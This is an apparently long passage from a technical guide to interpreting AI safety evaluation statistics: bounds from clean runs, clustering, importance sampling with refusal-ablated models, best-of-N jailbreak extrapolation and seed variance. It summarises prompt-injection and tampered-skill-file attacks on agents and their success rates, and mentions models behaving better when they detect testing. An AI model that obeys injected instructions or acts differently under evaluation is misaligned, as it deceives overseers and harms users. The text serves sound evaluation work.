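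Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Doctors know this approximation as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand argued for it in a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the first discussion in medical journals to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. For 30 trials, the rule gives 10% instead of the exact 9.5%, and for ten trials it gives 30% instead of 26%.

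Replacing 0.05 with another value changes the confidence level. A 99% bound uses 0.01 and gives 0.46% for 1,000 clean rollouts. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit uses 0.025 and is 0.37%. The one-sided bound is the natural choice for a clean run because the rate can't be below zero. Authors use both, though, and a reader who isn't told which one was used can misjudge the upper limit by about a fifth.

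The bound is not an estimate of the rate. When a side effect never appeared in trials and doctors reported it only later, drug regulators ask companies to use the rule of three to classify how common it is. This can make the side effect look more frequent than it is, according to the drug-safety review. Likewise, the upper bound for a clean test of 14 scenarios is 19% because the test is small, which gives no reason to think that a fifth of scenarios are unsafe.

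### Counting rollouts or families

The invented evaluation has 1,000 rollouts in 40 families, so a clean run gives two bounds:

| Unit | Clean results | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Family | 40 of 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |

The first bound applies to the average violation rate on the 200 test items, provided that repeated runs are independent. It holds even if some items are riskier than others. If a model is run once on each of two items and has a 10% chance of failing on each, the chance of no failures is 81%. If it never fails on one and has a 20% chance of failing on the other, the average rate is the same, but the chance of no failures is 80%. On a fixed set of items, uneven rates make a result of no failures slightly less likely, so the bound is conservative.

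The second bound applies to situations outside the test. If the 40 families are a random sample of the situations an agent will meet, then at most 7.2% of those situations would produce a violation within 25 rollouts. The average violation rate across all the situations is also at most 7.2%, because in the worst case consistent with the result, 7.2% of them produce a violation in every rollout and the rest never do.

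In the browser test in Anthropic's July 2026 system card, attackers made ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios and never succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with safeguards on. Counting all 1,290 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.23%. A claim about browser scenarios in general requires counting the 129 scenarios instead, which gives an upper bound of 2.3%.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested whether a fault detector would raise false alarms about healthy components of a simulated system. Before seeing the results, they chose to count whole components rather than smaller units. The detector raised no false alarms for 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each level of demand gives 0 of 54 and a bound of 5.4%. The full experiment ran 3,456,000 simulated episodes, and dividing 3 by that number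 would have given a bound of less than one in a million. Zhu and Chang based their safety claim on the 13.9%, which was below the 20% limit they had set in advance, and reported the 5.4% only as a descriptive figure.

### Clean runs from clustered tests

When evaluators sample new families, clustering makes a test with no failures more likely at the same true rate, because the sample can miss the kind of family that fails. With 1,000 independent rollouts and a failure rate of 1.2%, the chance of seeing no failures is about six in a million. If one family in 30 fails in 36% of its rollouts and the rest never fail, the average rate is still 1.2%, but a test of 40 random families has about a 26% chance of showing no failures. Evaluators who then treated the rollouts as independent would report an upper bound of 0.30%, a quarter of the true rate.

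Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula. In the invented evaluation, the effective sample size was 144, which would give a bound of 2.1%. But the formula is defined for a whole number of independent trials, which an effective sample size is not. More importantly, the design effect corrects the variance of a mean, whereas the bound depends on the probability of observing no failures. Two populations of families can have the same intra-cluster correlation but very different probabilities of producing no failures.

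| Assumption about the families | Upper bound on the average rate |
|---|---|
| All rollouts are independent | 0.30% |
| Correlation of 0.25, with rates that follow a beta distribution | 1.0% |
| Correlation of 0.25, with families that either never fail or all fail at one rate | 1.9% |
| Results within a family are identical | 7.2% |

The shortcut's 2.1% is higher than the values in both middle rows, so it is too cautious here. Kaur recommends a model that represents the clustering directly, such as the beta-binomial in the second row.

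These methods all need a value for the correlation, which a run with no failures can't provide because identical results contain no information about how failures would cluster. The evaluator has to use the correlation from earlier models that did fail, or count families and accept an upper bound of 7.2%.

### False certification

Kaur instead asks how often an unsafe system would pass. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability, and it is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives it for several test sizes. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

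| True violation rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A system that commits a violation once in 1,000 prompts would pass a test the size of AdvBench 59.4% of the time. The probability that a system with a clean result is unsafe also depends on how likely the system was to be unsafe before the test.

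To measure how far a clean run should change someone's mind, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the system has a worrying violation rate *p*. Under the second, its rate is half that, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that Kaur says safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

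$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 43%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability would fall to about 7%.

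To cut the odds by a factor *F*, an evaluator needs roughly 2 ln *F* / *p* clean prompts. Kaur gives the exact numbers:

| What the clean run should achieve | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
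| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The amount of testing needed before release depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing an unsafe system would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the system is unsafe start even. The developer should then release it only after those odds have fallen a hundredfold. If a safe system fails half as often as an unsafe one, that takes 915 prompts without a failure when the unsafe rate is 1%, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

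Kaur's two theorems follow from the same formula. Suppose *N* is the largest number of independent prompts that anyone can run. A clean test can then meet the chosen standard if the violation rate is above about 2 ln *F* / *N* (the first theorem), but not if it is below that, however varied the prompts (the second). With 100,000 prompts and the weakest standard in the table, halving the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 violations per 100,000 prompts. For rarer harms, Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

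Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, but the result is useful because a developer can apply it before paying for the test. A developer can get around the boundary in two ways. The first is a stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers. This raises the rate being measured, so fewer prompts are needed, but the claim then covers a broader class of behaviour. The second is to replace thousands of fixed prompts with a skilled attack campaign, as in Kaur's earlier example, but this works only if the campaign usually fails against acceptable systems. If an attack works 90% of the time on safe and unsafe systems alike, its failure is no evidence that a system is safe. To measure the success rate on unsafe systems, a laboratory needs a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their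 tests detect the capability.

### One observed failure

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that has exactly one violation. For the same two hypotheses, the likelihood ratio of a single violation is

$$\Lambda_1=2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio is 1.54 for one failure and 0.77 for a clean run. One failure therefore raises the odds of the worse rate by more than a clean run lowers them, since 1.54 is further from 1 in ratio terms. When the worse rate is twice the other, the two results are equally strong evidence if the worse rate is about 0.69/*n*, which is 0.133% for 520 prompts and 0.069% for 1,000 independent rollouts. A single failure is more informative than a clean run below that rate and less informative above it.

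At twice the crossing rate, one failure favours neither hypothesis, and above that rate it favours the safer one. For example, a test of 520 prompts should produce 5.2 violations on average if the true rate is 1%, and 2.6 if it is 0.5%. Seeing only one violation lowers the odds of the 1% rate about sevenfold, and seeing none lowers them about fourteenfold. Kaur's finding that the clean run is stronger evidence at these rates therefore mostly compares two reassuring results.

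The crossing point also depends on how far the alternative rate is below the worrying rate. If the alternative were a hundredth of the worrying rate instead of half, the crossing point for 520 prompts would rise from 0.13% to about 0.45%, and a single failure would be the stronger evidence over a wider range of rates.

Neither calculation applies to a claim that the system never breaks the rule. One confirmed violation disproves that claim, and no number of clean rollouts can prove it. Kaur similarly argues that a harmful output testers can reproduce shows that the system can produce it, while a clean run provides little evidence about whether it can.

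### Test prompts and real use

All of these numbers assume that trials are independent and that the test prompts represent the use in question. The second assumption matters more, because more testing can't correct for it when it is false. If a system always fails on requests that make up half of real use but are missing from the test, every test will show zero failures while half of the system's real answers are violations.

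Kaur checked how closely two popular tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity in word use to one another and 0.057 to the real queries, and a comparison of embeddings gave nearly the same result. The real queries came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers write. Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks that building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

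A clean run is also weak evidence if the developer has worked on the families in the test. Suppose the developer of the original system repairs families A, B and C and reruns the evaluation with no violations. The 40 families are no longer a random sample, because the developer fixed the ones that failed. The 7.2% bound would be valid only if the rerun used 40 new families. The same problem arises if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

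*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how many people the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they checked for adverse effects whenever a study reports zero. In a safety evaluation, detection depends on the judge. If the judge catches 80% of violations, 1,000 rollouts with no detected violations put an upper limit of 0.37% on the true rate, compared with 0.30% for a perfect judge. If the judge always misses one kind of violation, the rollouts set no limit on the rate of that kind.

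### No successful attacks in 140 runs

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested web-browsing agents on simulated websites containing hand-written prompt injections. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in 140 runs of multi-step tasks, and Saban reports an upper bound of 2.60% on the attack success rate. This is the upper end of a two-sided interval. The one-sided bound would be 2.1%.

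The 140 runs combine four phases of testing and two models, so they are not independent trials of one system. Based on the numbers in each phase, Sonnet 4.6 had 82 of the runs and GPT-5.4 had 58, which gives separate two-sided limits of about 4.4% and 6.2%. The phases add up to 140 only if they include four runs that contained no attack. GPT-5.4 also ran out of steps on all ten of its email tasks in one phase, so those runs may have given the attacks less opportunity.

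The tasks also overlap. Two of the four phases, with 76 of the runs, used only three tasks between them: requesting leave, adding a product to a shopping basket and replying to an email. If we treated these three tasks as a sample of everything people do in a browser, seeing no failures on them would give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate.

The zero also depends on leaving out a task that asked for a bank balance. Saban excluded it because the correct answer stored in the test no longer matched the one on the page. Both models had stopped work on that task when an attack banner said it was already complete. With the task included, the result is 2 successful attacks in 158 runs, with an upper limit of 4.49%. Saban reports both versions and calls the exclusion conservative, but it favours the headline result. The outdated answer made it impossible to score whether the agent had read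 the balance correctly, but it didn't affect whether the agent obeyed the banner, so the two successful attacks should count.

Another attack succeeded on Sonnet 4.6 in an early version of one phase but failed after Saban fixed a bug and repeated the phase. Saban attributes the difference to random variation in the model's output. That may be right, but a bound on rare failures is meant to cover violations that appear in one run and not in the next.

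Saban's main comparison still holds despite these problems. Earlier studies had reported success rates of 25% to 98% for similar attacks, mostly on older models. If the true rate were 25%, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would be about 3 in 10,000, even with only 28 independent trials. The study is good evidence that these hand-written attacks work much less often on the newer models in these tasks, but much weaker evidence that their success rate is at most 2.60%.

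It also includes an unusually clear example of a clean result that doesn't carry over to other uses. Saban gave the same two models coding tasks, with malicious instructions hidden in "skill files" that coding agents load at the start of a session. The most effective attack succeeded in 40 of 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4.

### Making rare failures common

Counting failures in a few hundred samples can't measure a rate of one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues instead use *importance sampling*, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a copy of the model altered to misbehave often, then correct for the alteration.

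To make the copy, they find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it so that the model refuses less. For each answer *x* that the copy produces, they calculate the probability *p*(*x*) that the original model would have given the same answer and the probability *q*(*x*) that the copy would. A judge sets *h*(*x*) to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from *k* answers is

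$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers one time in 10,000, and the copy gives the same answers one time in ten. About 50 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful. Each harmful answer gets a weight of 0.001, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones.

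The method is inaccurate if the copy behaves too differently from the original. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' probabilities for each word, or switch to the original after the first few words, and choose the settings using a tenth of the requests. Across five small models, estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and in tests of sycophancy and invented facts, this advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

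The main assumption is that the copy fails in the same ways as the original. Blending ensures that the copy could produce any answer the original could. But if the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy hardly ever gives, a sample of 1,000 will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. Comparing the estimates with direct counts can't rule this out for the rarest failures, because a failure rate of one in 10,000 produces only one failure on average in 10,000 samples, and the comparison leaves out requests with a count of zero. One published estimate is five in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

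Judge errors can also inflate the estimate. Refusals are more likely from the original model than from the copy, so they get a weight above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary refusal in 1,000 answers, the estimated failure rate rises by at least 0.1 percentage points, ten times the rate of one in 10,000 that the evaluator is trying to measure. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

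An accurate estimate for one request may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each request. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading hostility to foreigners was about one in eight million, but it was 28% for one of the rewordings.

To get from tested requests to new ones, they turn to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If *F*(*t*) is the share of requests whose chance of a harmful answer is at most *t*, the probability that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds *t* is

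$$1-F(t)^n.$$

They estimated *F* from 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the maximum among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request appeared in both sets. The result therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests more than predictions about new kinds of request. Jones and colleagues, who forecast risks at the scale of real deployments, rely on a similar assumption: they hope past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. They leave checking whether an evaluation set reaches far enough into the tail to later work.

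### Predicting success over more attempts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from 100 attempts per request to predict the share of harmful requests that an attacker would get through within 1,000 attempts.

The simplest prediction takes each request's observed success rate and assumes it is exact. A request that resisted all 100 attempts then has a rate of zero and would resist forever, so the prediction is too low. Feng and colleagues instead assume that the requests' true success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which they estimate from all the requests together. Under this assumption, the share of requests that still resist after *N* attempts shrinks in proportion to *N*⁻ᵃ when *N* is large. If *S*(*n*) is the share that the attacker got through in *n*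 attempts, the prediction is

$$S(N)\approx 1-\bigl(1-S(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

For example, if 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, the share that has not succeeded should fall from 30% to about 12% after 1,000 attempts, for a success rate of about 88%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges, running 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true rates. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, and their method predicted 89.4% while the simple method predicted 77.2%.

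The prediction depends most on requests that almost never succeed, and the data on those requests are the thinnest. A beta distribution assumes that every request has some chance of success, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% if the attacker keeps trying. Feng and colleagues describe a version that allows for some unbreakable requests, but 100 attempts aren't enough to distinguish an unbreakable request from one that succeeds once in 10,000. The beta distribution passed their statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations, and their remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates.

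They also tested the method only where attacks work well. The true success rate within 1,000 attempts was at least 72% in every combination, so the low average error doesn't show that the method is accurate for a system that almost always resists. If no attack succeeds during a run, the method can't give a useful estimate, because the best-fitting beta distribution puts every request's success rate at practically zero and predicts no successes at any number of attempts. Importance sampling can still produce an estimate in that case, since the altered copy fails even when the original hasn't.

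## Reporting each random seed

The bounds, intervals and worst-family rates so far all pool the repeated runs. Reporting each seed separately shows how much a result depends on which seed the evaluator used. The table does this for the invented evaluation.

| Seed | Violations | Rate | Families with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 1 (A) |
| 2 | 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 2 (A, B) |
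| 3 | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 1 (A) |
| 4 | 5 of 200 | 2.5% | 3 (A, B, C) |
| 5 | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 1 (A) |

The system and the items are the same in every row, yet the rate on seed 4 is five times the rate on seeds 3 and 5. An evaluator who ran only seed 3 or seed 5 would report one violation, and none in families B and C. If the developer had already repaired item A1, those two passes would have had no violations.

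### What changes between runs

Outputs can vary for reasons other than the random choice of words, which the seed controls. Even at temperature zero, Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B produced exactly the same text on all five seeds for only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

Larsen attributes this to the arithmetic of graphics chips. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), an analysis of randomness in AI agents, calls that explanation incomplete. Drawing on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, it points out that a chip can repeat the same calculation exactly. But a server groups requests into batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Rounding then differs slightly, which occasionally makes a different word the most likely, so the answer to one person's request can depend on who else is using the server.

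The serving software can also change results. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied what happens when a server reuses stored work from an earlier request, sending requests one at a time to rule out the effect of other users. It cites another study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

In agent evaluations, runs can also differ because the state of the agent's tools and surroundings changes. If nobody restores the simulated mailbox between runs, an email that the agent deleted on seed 1 is missing on seed 2, so the agent can't commit the same violation again. Live websites and clocks change between runs too.

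A grader can label identical answers differently. Larsen's judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels on 1 of the 643 prompts for which Llama's five answers were identical, and on 9 of the 154 such prompts for Qwen. An evaluator who stores the transcripts can measure this variation by grading the same ones twice.

Comparing seeds won't reveal a grader's consistent mistakes. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the judge model fixed and changed only the wording of its instructions. Across 400 harmful behaviours and six tested models, this moved the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. An evaluator who uses one set of instructions on all five seeds will see none of that variation.

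### Seeds in hosted models

People who run a model on their own machines can control much of this. For example, SGLang, a program for serving models, has an optional deterministic mode. Companies that host models promise less. In *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed. It tells developers to watch the system fingerprint, a code for its server configuration, which may change a few times a year. Even when the seed and the fingerprint both match, some variation is "not uncommon", according to Microsoft's *reproducible output*.

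Some services no longer support seed or temperature settings. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that one of the company's interfaces has no seed setting and that another marks it as deprecated. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. With a model like that, "seed 3" can only mean the third run, so the evaluator should call it "run 3". Readers who see a seed number will assume the run can be reproduced.

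Evaluators also have to record the conditions at the time of each run. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used two models through the hosting company Together without setting a seed. It discloses having no record of the exact model revision, the hardware or the quantization (how far the host had rounded the model's weights to save memory). Nobody can now tell whether a different result on the same prompts would be due to chance or a changed model. Saving the date, the settings and any fingerprint with each rollout takes a few lines of code.

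Even a seed that reproduces a run exactly only repeats one draw. If seed 3 always gives the same single violation, the evaluator has a reproducible underestimate. Reusing the seed also doesn't remove chance differences between two versions of a model, because a small change in the model can change the words it generates and then its answer.

### Prediction noise and data noise

The five rates have a mean of 1.2%. Their standard deviation, in percentage points, is

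$$s=\sqrt{\frac{(-0.2)^2+0.3^2+(-0.7)^2+1.3^2+(-0.7)^2}{4}}=0.84,$$

and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.37 for their mean. The clustered standard error of the same mean was 0.91. The smaller figure holds the 200 items fixed and describes how much the average would change if the evaluator made another five passes through them. The larger one describes how much it would change with 40 new families.

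Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the two kinds of uncertainty names. *Prediction noise* comes from the different answers a model gives to one question, and *data noise* from the choice of questions. If *A* is the score, *x* the question and *ε* the seed, the total variance of one score is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A]=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data noise}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}.$$

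The first term is the variance of the questions' average scores, and the second is the average variance within a question. Averaging over more seeds shrinks only the second, and rerunning the same questions never reveals the first. In Wang's example, two models each answer 100 true-or-false questions and score 50 and 52. Each model always gives the same answers, so every rerun would show the same two-point lead. But each score has a standard deviation of about five points over the choice of questions, so another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

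Most of the noise in the invented evaluation is data noise, so extra runs of the same families add little to its effective sample size. If items vary independently from seed to seed, even an unlimited number of seeds would lower the clustered standard error only from 0.91 points to about 0.88. Wang allows evaluators to ignore data noise when they care only about a specific set of questions, as in a driving test with a published question list. The same applies to a developer who reruns a fixed list of old attacks to check that every repair still holds.

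Data noise matters less when comparing two models on the same questions, because much of it cancels out if both find the same questions hard. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in these comparisons. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 12 points for a significant result if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one answer per question. Pairing the questions and averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Extra seeds therefore help more when comparing two versions of a system than when estimating how one will do on new families. However, Wang's data come from tests of ability, and an item like A1, which fails on every seed, has no prediction noise to remove.

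The standard error of 0.37 is also larger than the 0.20 from resampling each item's runs separately. That method assumes that items vary independently, but all four unstable items failed together on seed 4. If they were independent, the violations would be spread this unevenly over the seeds only about 2.4% of the time. In a real evaluation, that would be a reason to check whether something else changed during the fourth pass, such as the server configuration or a mailbox that nobody had reset.

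### Three studies of repeated runs

Published studies seem to disagree about how much repeated runs matter. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) as the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, so a single run would misclassify about 7.5% of prompts. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three runs and 97.8% with ten. A single run agreed with the majority of five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt in most cases, more at high temperatures, and ten when combining temperatures.

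Agreement with the majority is the wrong target for rare failures, because a majority vote discards them. If a prompt gets 19 refusals and one harmful answer, this measure counts the run with the harmful answer as the incorrect result. A random sample of three of the 20 runs would include that run only 15% of the time.

Larsen's own data contain many such prompts. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. In about 31% of those 454, fewer than one answer in five complied, so an attacker should expect to need more than five tries. For each of these combinations, three runs would more likely than not produce no compliant answer.

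In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater tested four models on about 225 prompts. With three runs per prompt at temperature zero, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. The average failure rate was 14.4%, so the remaining pairs must have failed in about 79% of their runs on average, which means that three runs mostly found failures that happen nearly every time.

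Broadwater then ran every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, and models with similar scores in the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimates took 20 to 50 runs to settle. The study shows that three runs miss failures, but Broadwater doesn't say how many of the clean pairs later failed. The study counts both harmful and incoherent answers as failures.

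Broadwater writes that the failure rate rose with the number of runs before levelling off. The share of prompts with at least one failure does rise with more runs, but the expected average failure rate over runs doesn't, because a prompt's first run is as likely to fail as its hundredth.

The third study looks more reassuring. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with tampered "skills", which are packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It ran 60 cases, two from each of 30 risk categories, three times with GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex software. The attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, an average of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The number of successes was the same in all three runs in 16 categories, and it varied by at most one in 27.

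The finding that 27 categories varied by at most one success is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because a category with two cases can only have zero, one or two successes. If every case had succeeded at random 43.9% of the time, about 22 of the 30 categories would still have varied by at most one. Only about five would have had equal counts, so the 16 categories that did have them show that many cases behave consistently. Equal counts can still hide a change, since a category's one success could come from a different case in each run. Jin, Zeng and colleagues treat the category results as rough diagnostics for this reason.

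All three results can be true because an average over many items can stay steady while single items change. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) measured this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Run-to-run differences were large for individual items but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall mean, while differences related to the choice of judge made up 73%. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, found a similar pattern across five runs of one model. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

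A model's headline score can also stay nearly constant across seeds while its safety results vary. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested agents that bargain on a user's behalf. On three seeds, Qwen3.5-9B had success rates of 30%, 30% and 29%, but it obeyed injected instructions 57%, 46% and 47% of the time. The rate of obeying injected instructions is based on fewer cases, so it varies more by chance.

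Average scores can also vary too much between runs to rank systems. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on 500 software tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. They warn that a published improvement of two or three points may be noise.

### Choosing the number of seeds

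If an item fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the probability of seeing at least one failure in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The last column gives the smallest *k* for which this probability reaches 95%.

| Failure rate per run | Caught in 3 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
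| 1% | 3% | 5% | 18% | 299 |

If a model fails an item 5% of the time, three runs have only a 14% chance of including a failure. Three runs are enough to keep one unlucky answer from deciding the item's label, but not to show that the item is safe.

A weakness is easier to detect when related items share it. If each of the 20 items in a family fails independently 5% of the time, three seeds give 60 chances to see a failure, and at least one appears about 95% of the time. Three seeds may therefore be enough to find a weak family, even though they would miss most of the weak items in it.

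An evaluator who needs both breadth and depth can run all 200 items on five seeds and a random 20 of them on 60 seeds. The extra seeds require another 1,100 rollouts, slightly more than the 1,000 in the five-seed test. The results for those 20 items belong in a separate row, because items with more runs have more chances to show a violation. For comparing two systems, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power analysis, which calculates how many runs the evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size.

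Evaluators have to set the number of seeds in the plan before the first run. In the invented evaluation, the pooled rate was 1.0% after three seeds and 1.4% after four, so an evaluator free to stop at any point could choose which rate to report. The number can even change which model looks safer. When Angell and colleagues sampled the same requests thousands of times, Llama at first gave at least one harmful answer to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more requests than Qwen.

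### Publishing the matrix

The most useful thing to publish is a matrix with one row per item, one column per seed and a mark for each violation, plus each item's family label. For the invented evaluation, this is a spreadsheet of 1,000 cells. Readers can use it to recalculate the pooled rate, the worst-family rate and the clustered interval, or to regroup the items. Codes can replace the prompts to avoid revealing dangerous requests.

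The matrix also needs a separate mark for runs without a result. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in one software benchmark when it tested two of its models, because of infrastructure problems. If a blank cell could mean either a safe run or a missing one, readers couldn't tell how much of the test was run.

Below the matrix, the evaluator gives the violations for each seed, the number of seeds planned and the number completed. A note should explain what the seed controlled, whether the environment was reset before each run, and which grader scored the results. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* reports the rate for every seed and puts the standard deviation and the 95% interval in separate columns, which makes them hard to confuse.

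### Misuses of repeated seeds

A developer who publishes only the best seed would report 0.5% for the invented evaluation, less than half the average across seeds. A team can introduce the same bias in good faith if it repeats only the evaluation runs that look bad and publishes the second result.

Another mistake is to print "1.2% ± 0.84" without saying that 0.84 is the standard deviation across single passes, because readers may take the range for a confidence interval. With five seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, not 1.96, so it runs from about 0.2% to 2.2%. That interval covers only repeated runs on the same 200 items.

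In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make text generators safer and reported standard deviations across three seeds. In one test, attack success fell from 51.7% (standard deviation 0.6) to 42.7% (3.1). Those standard deviations alone would suggest a margin of roughly ±3.6 points on the 9-point improvement, but their paired 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 15.7 points, which is nearly twice as wide.

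Evaluators can also lose violations by averaging scores over seeds before applying a threshold. Some judges, including the one Angell and colleagues used, score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). If the five answers to an item score 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.2. An evaluator who counts an item as a violation only when its average reaches 0.5 will record this item as safe, as a majority vote would. Applying the threshold to each answer before counting violations keeps the harmful answer in the results.

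## Writing the results table and checking a published one

An evaluator with the full matrix of items and seeds can summarise the twelve violations in many ways. The table compares the main summaries for the invented evaluation. Its third column lists the families a reader could identify if the evaluator published only that row's result.

| Summary | Result | Families a reader could find | Question it answers |
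|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 1.2% (12 of 1,000) | None | How often does a rollout in this test break the rule? |
| Clustered 95% interval | −0.6% to 3.0% | None | How different could the average be with 40 other families? |
| Three-standard-deviation rule | 0.31% (3 of 975) | A, if the evaluator names the dropped family | How often do the remaining families fail? |
| 10% trimmed mean or median | 0% | None | What does a typical family do? |
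| Majority vote over five seeds | 1.0% (2 of 200 items) | A, if the evaluator lists the items | Which items fail in most runs? |
| One random item per family | 0% to 4% | Any, all or none, depending on the draw | How often does a smaller test see a violation? |
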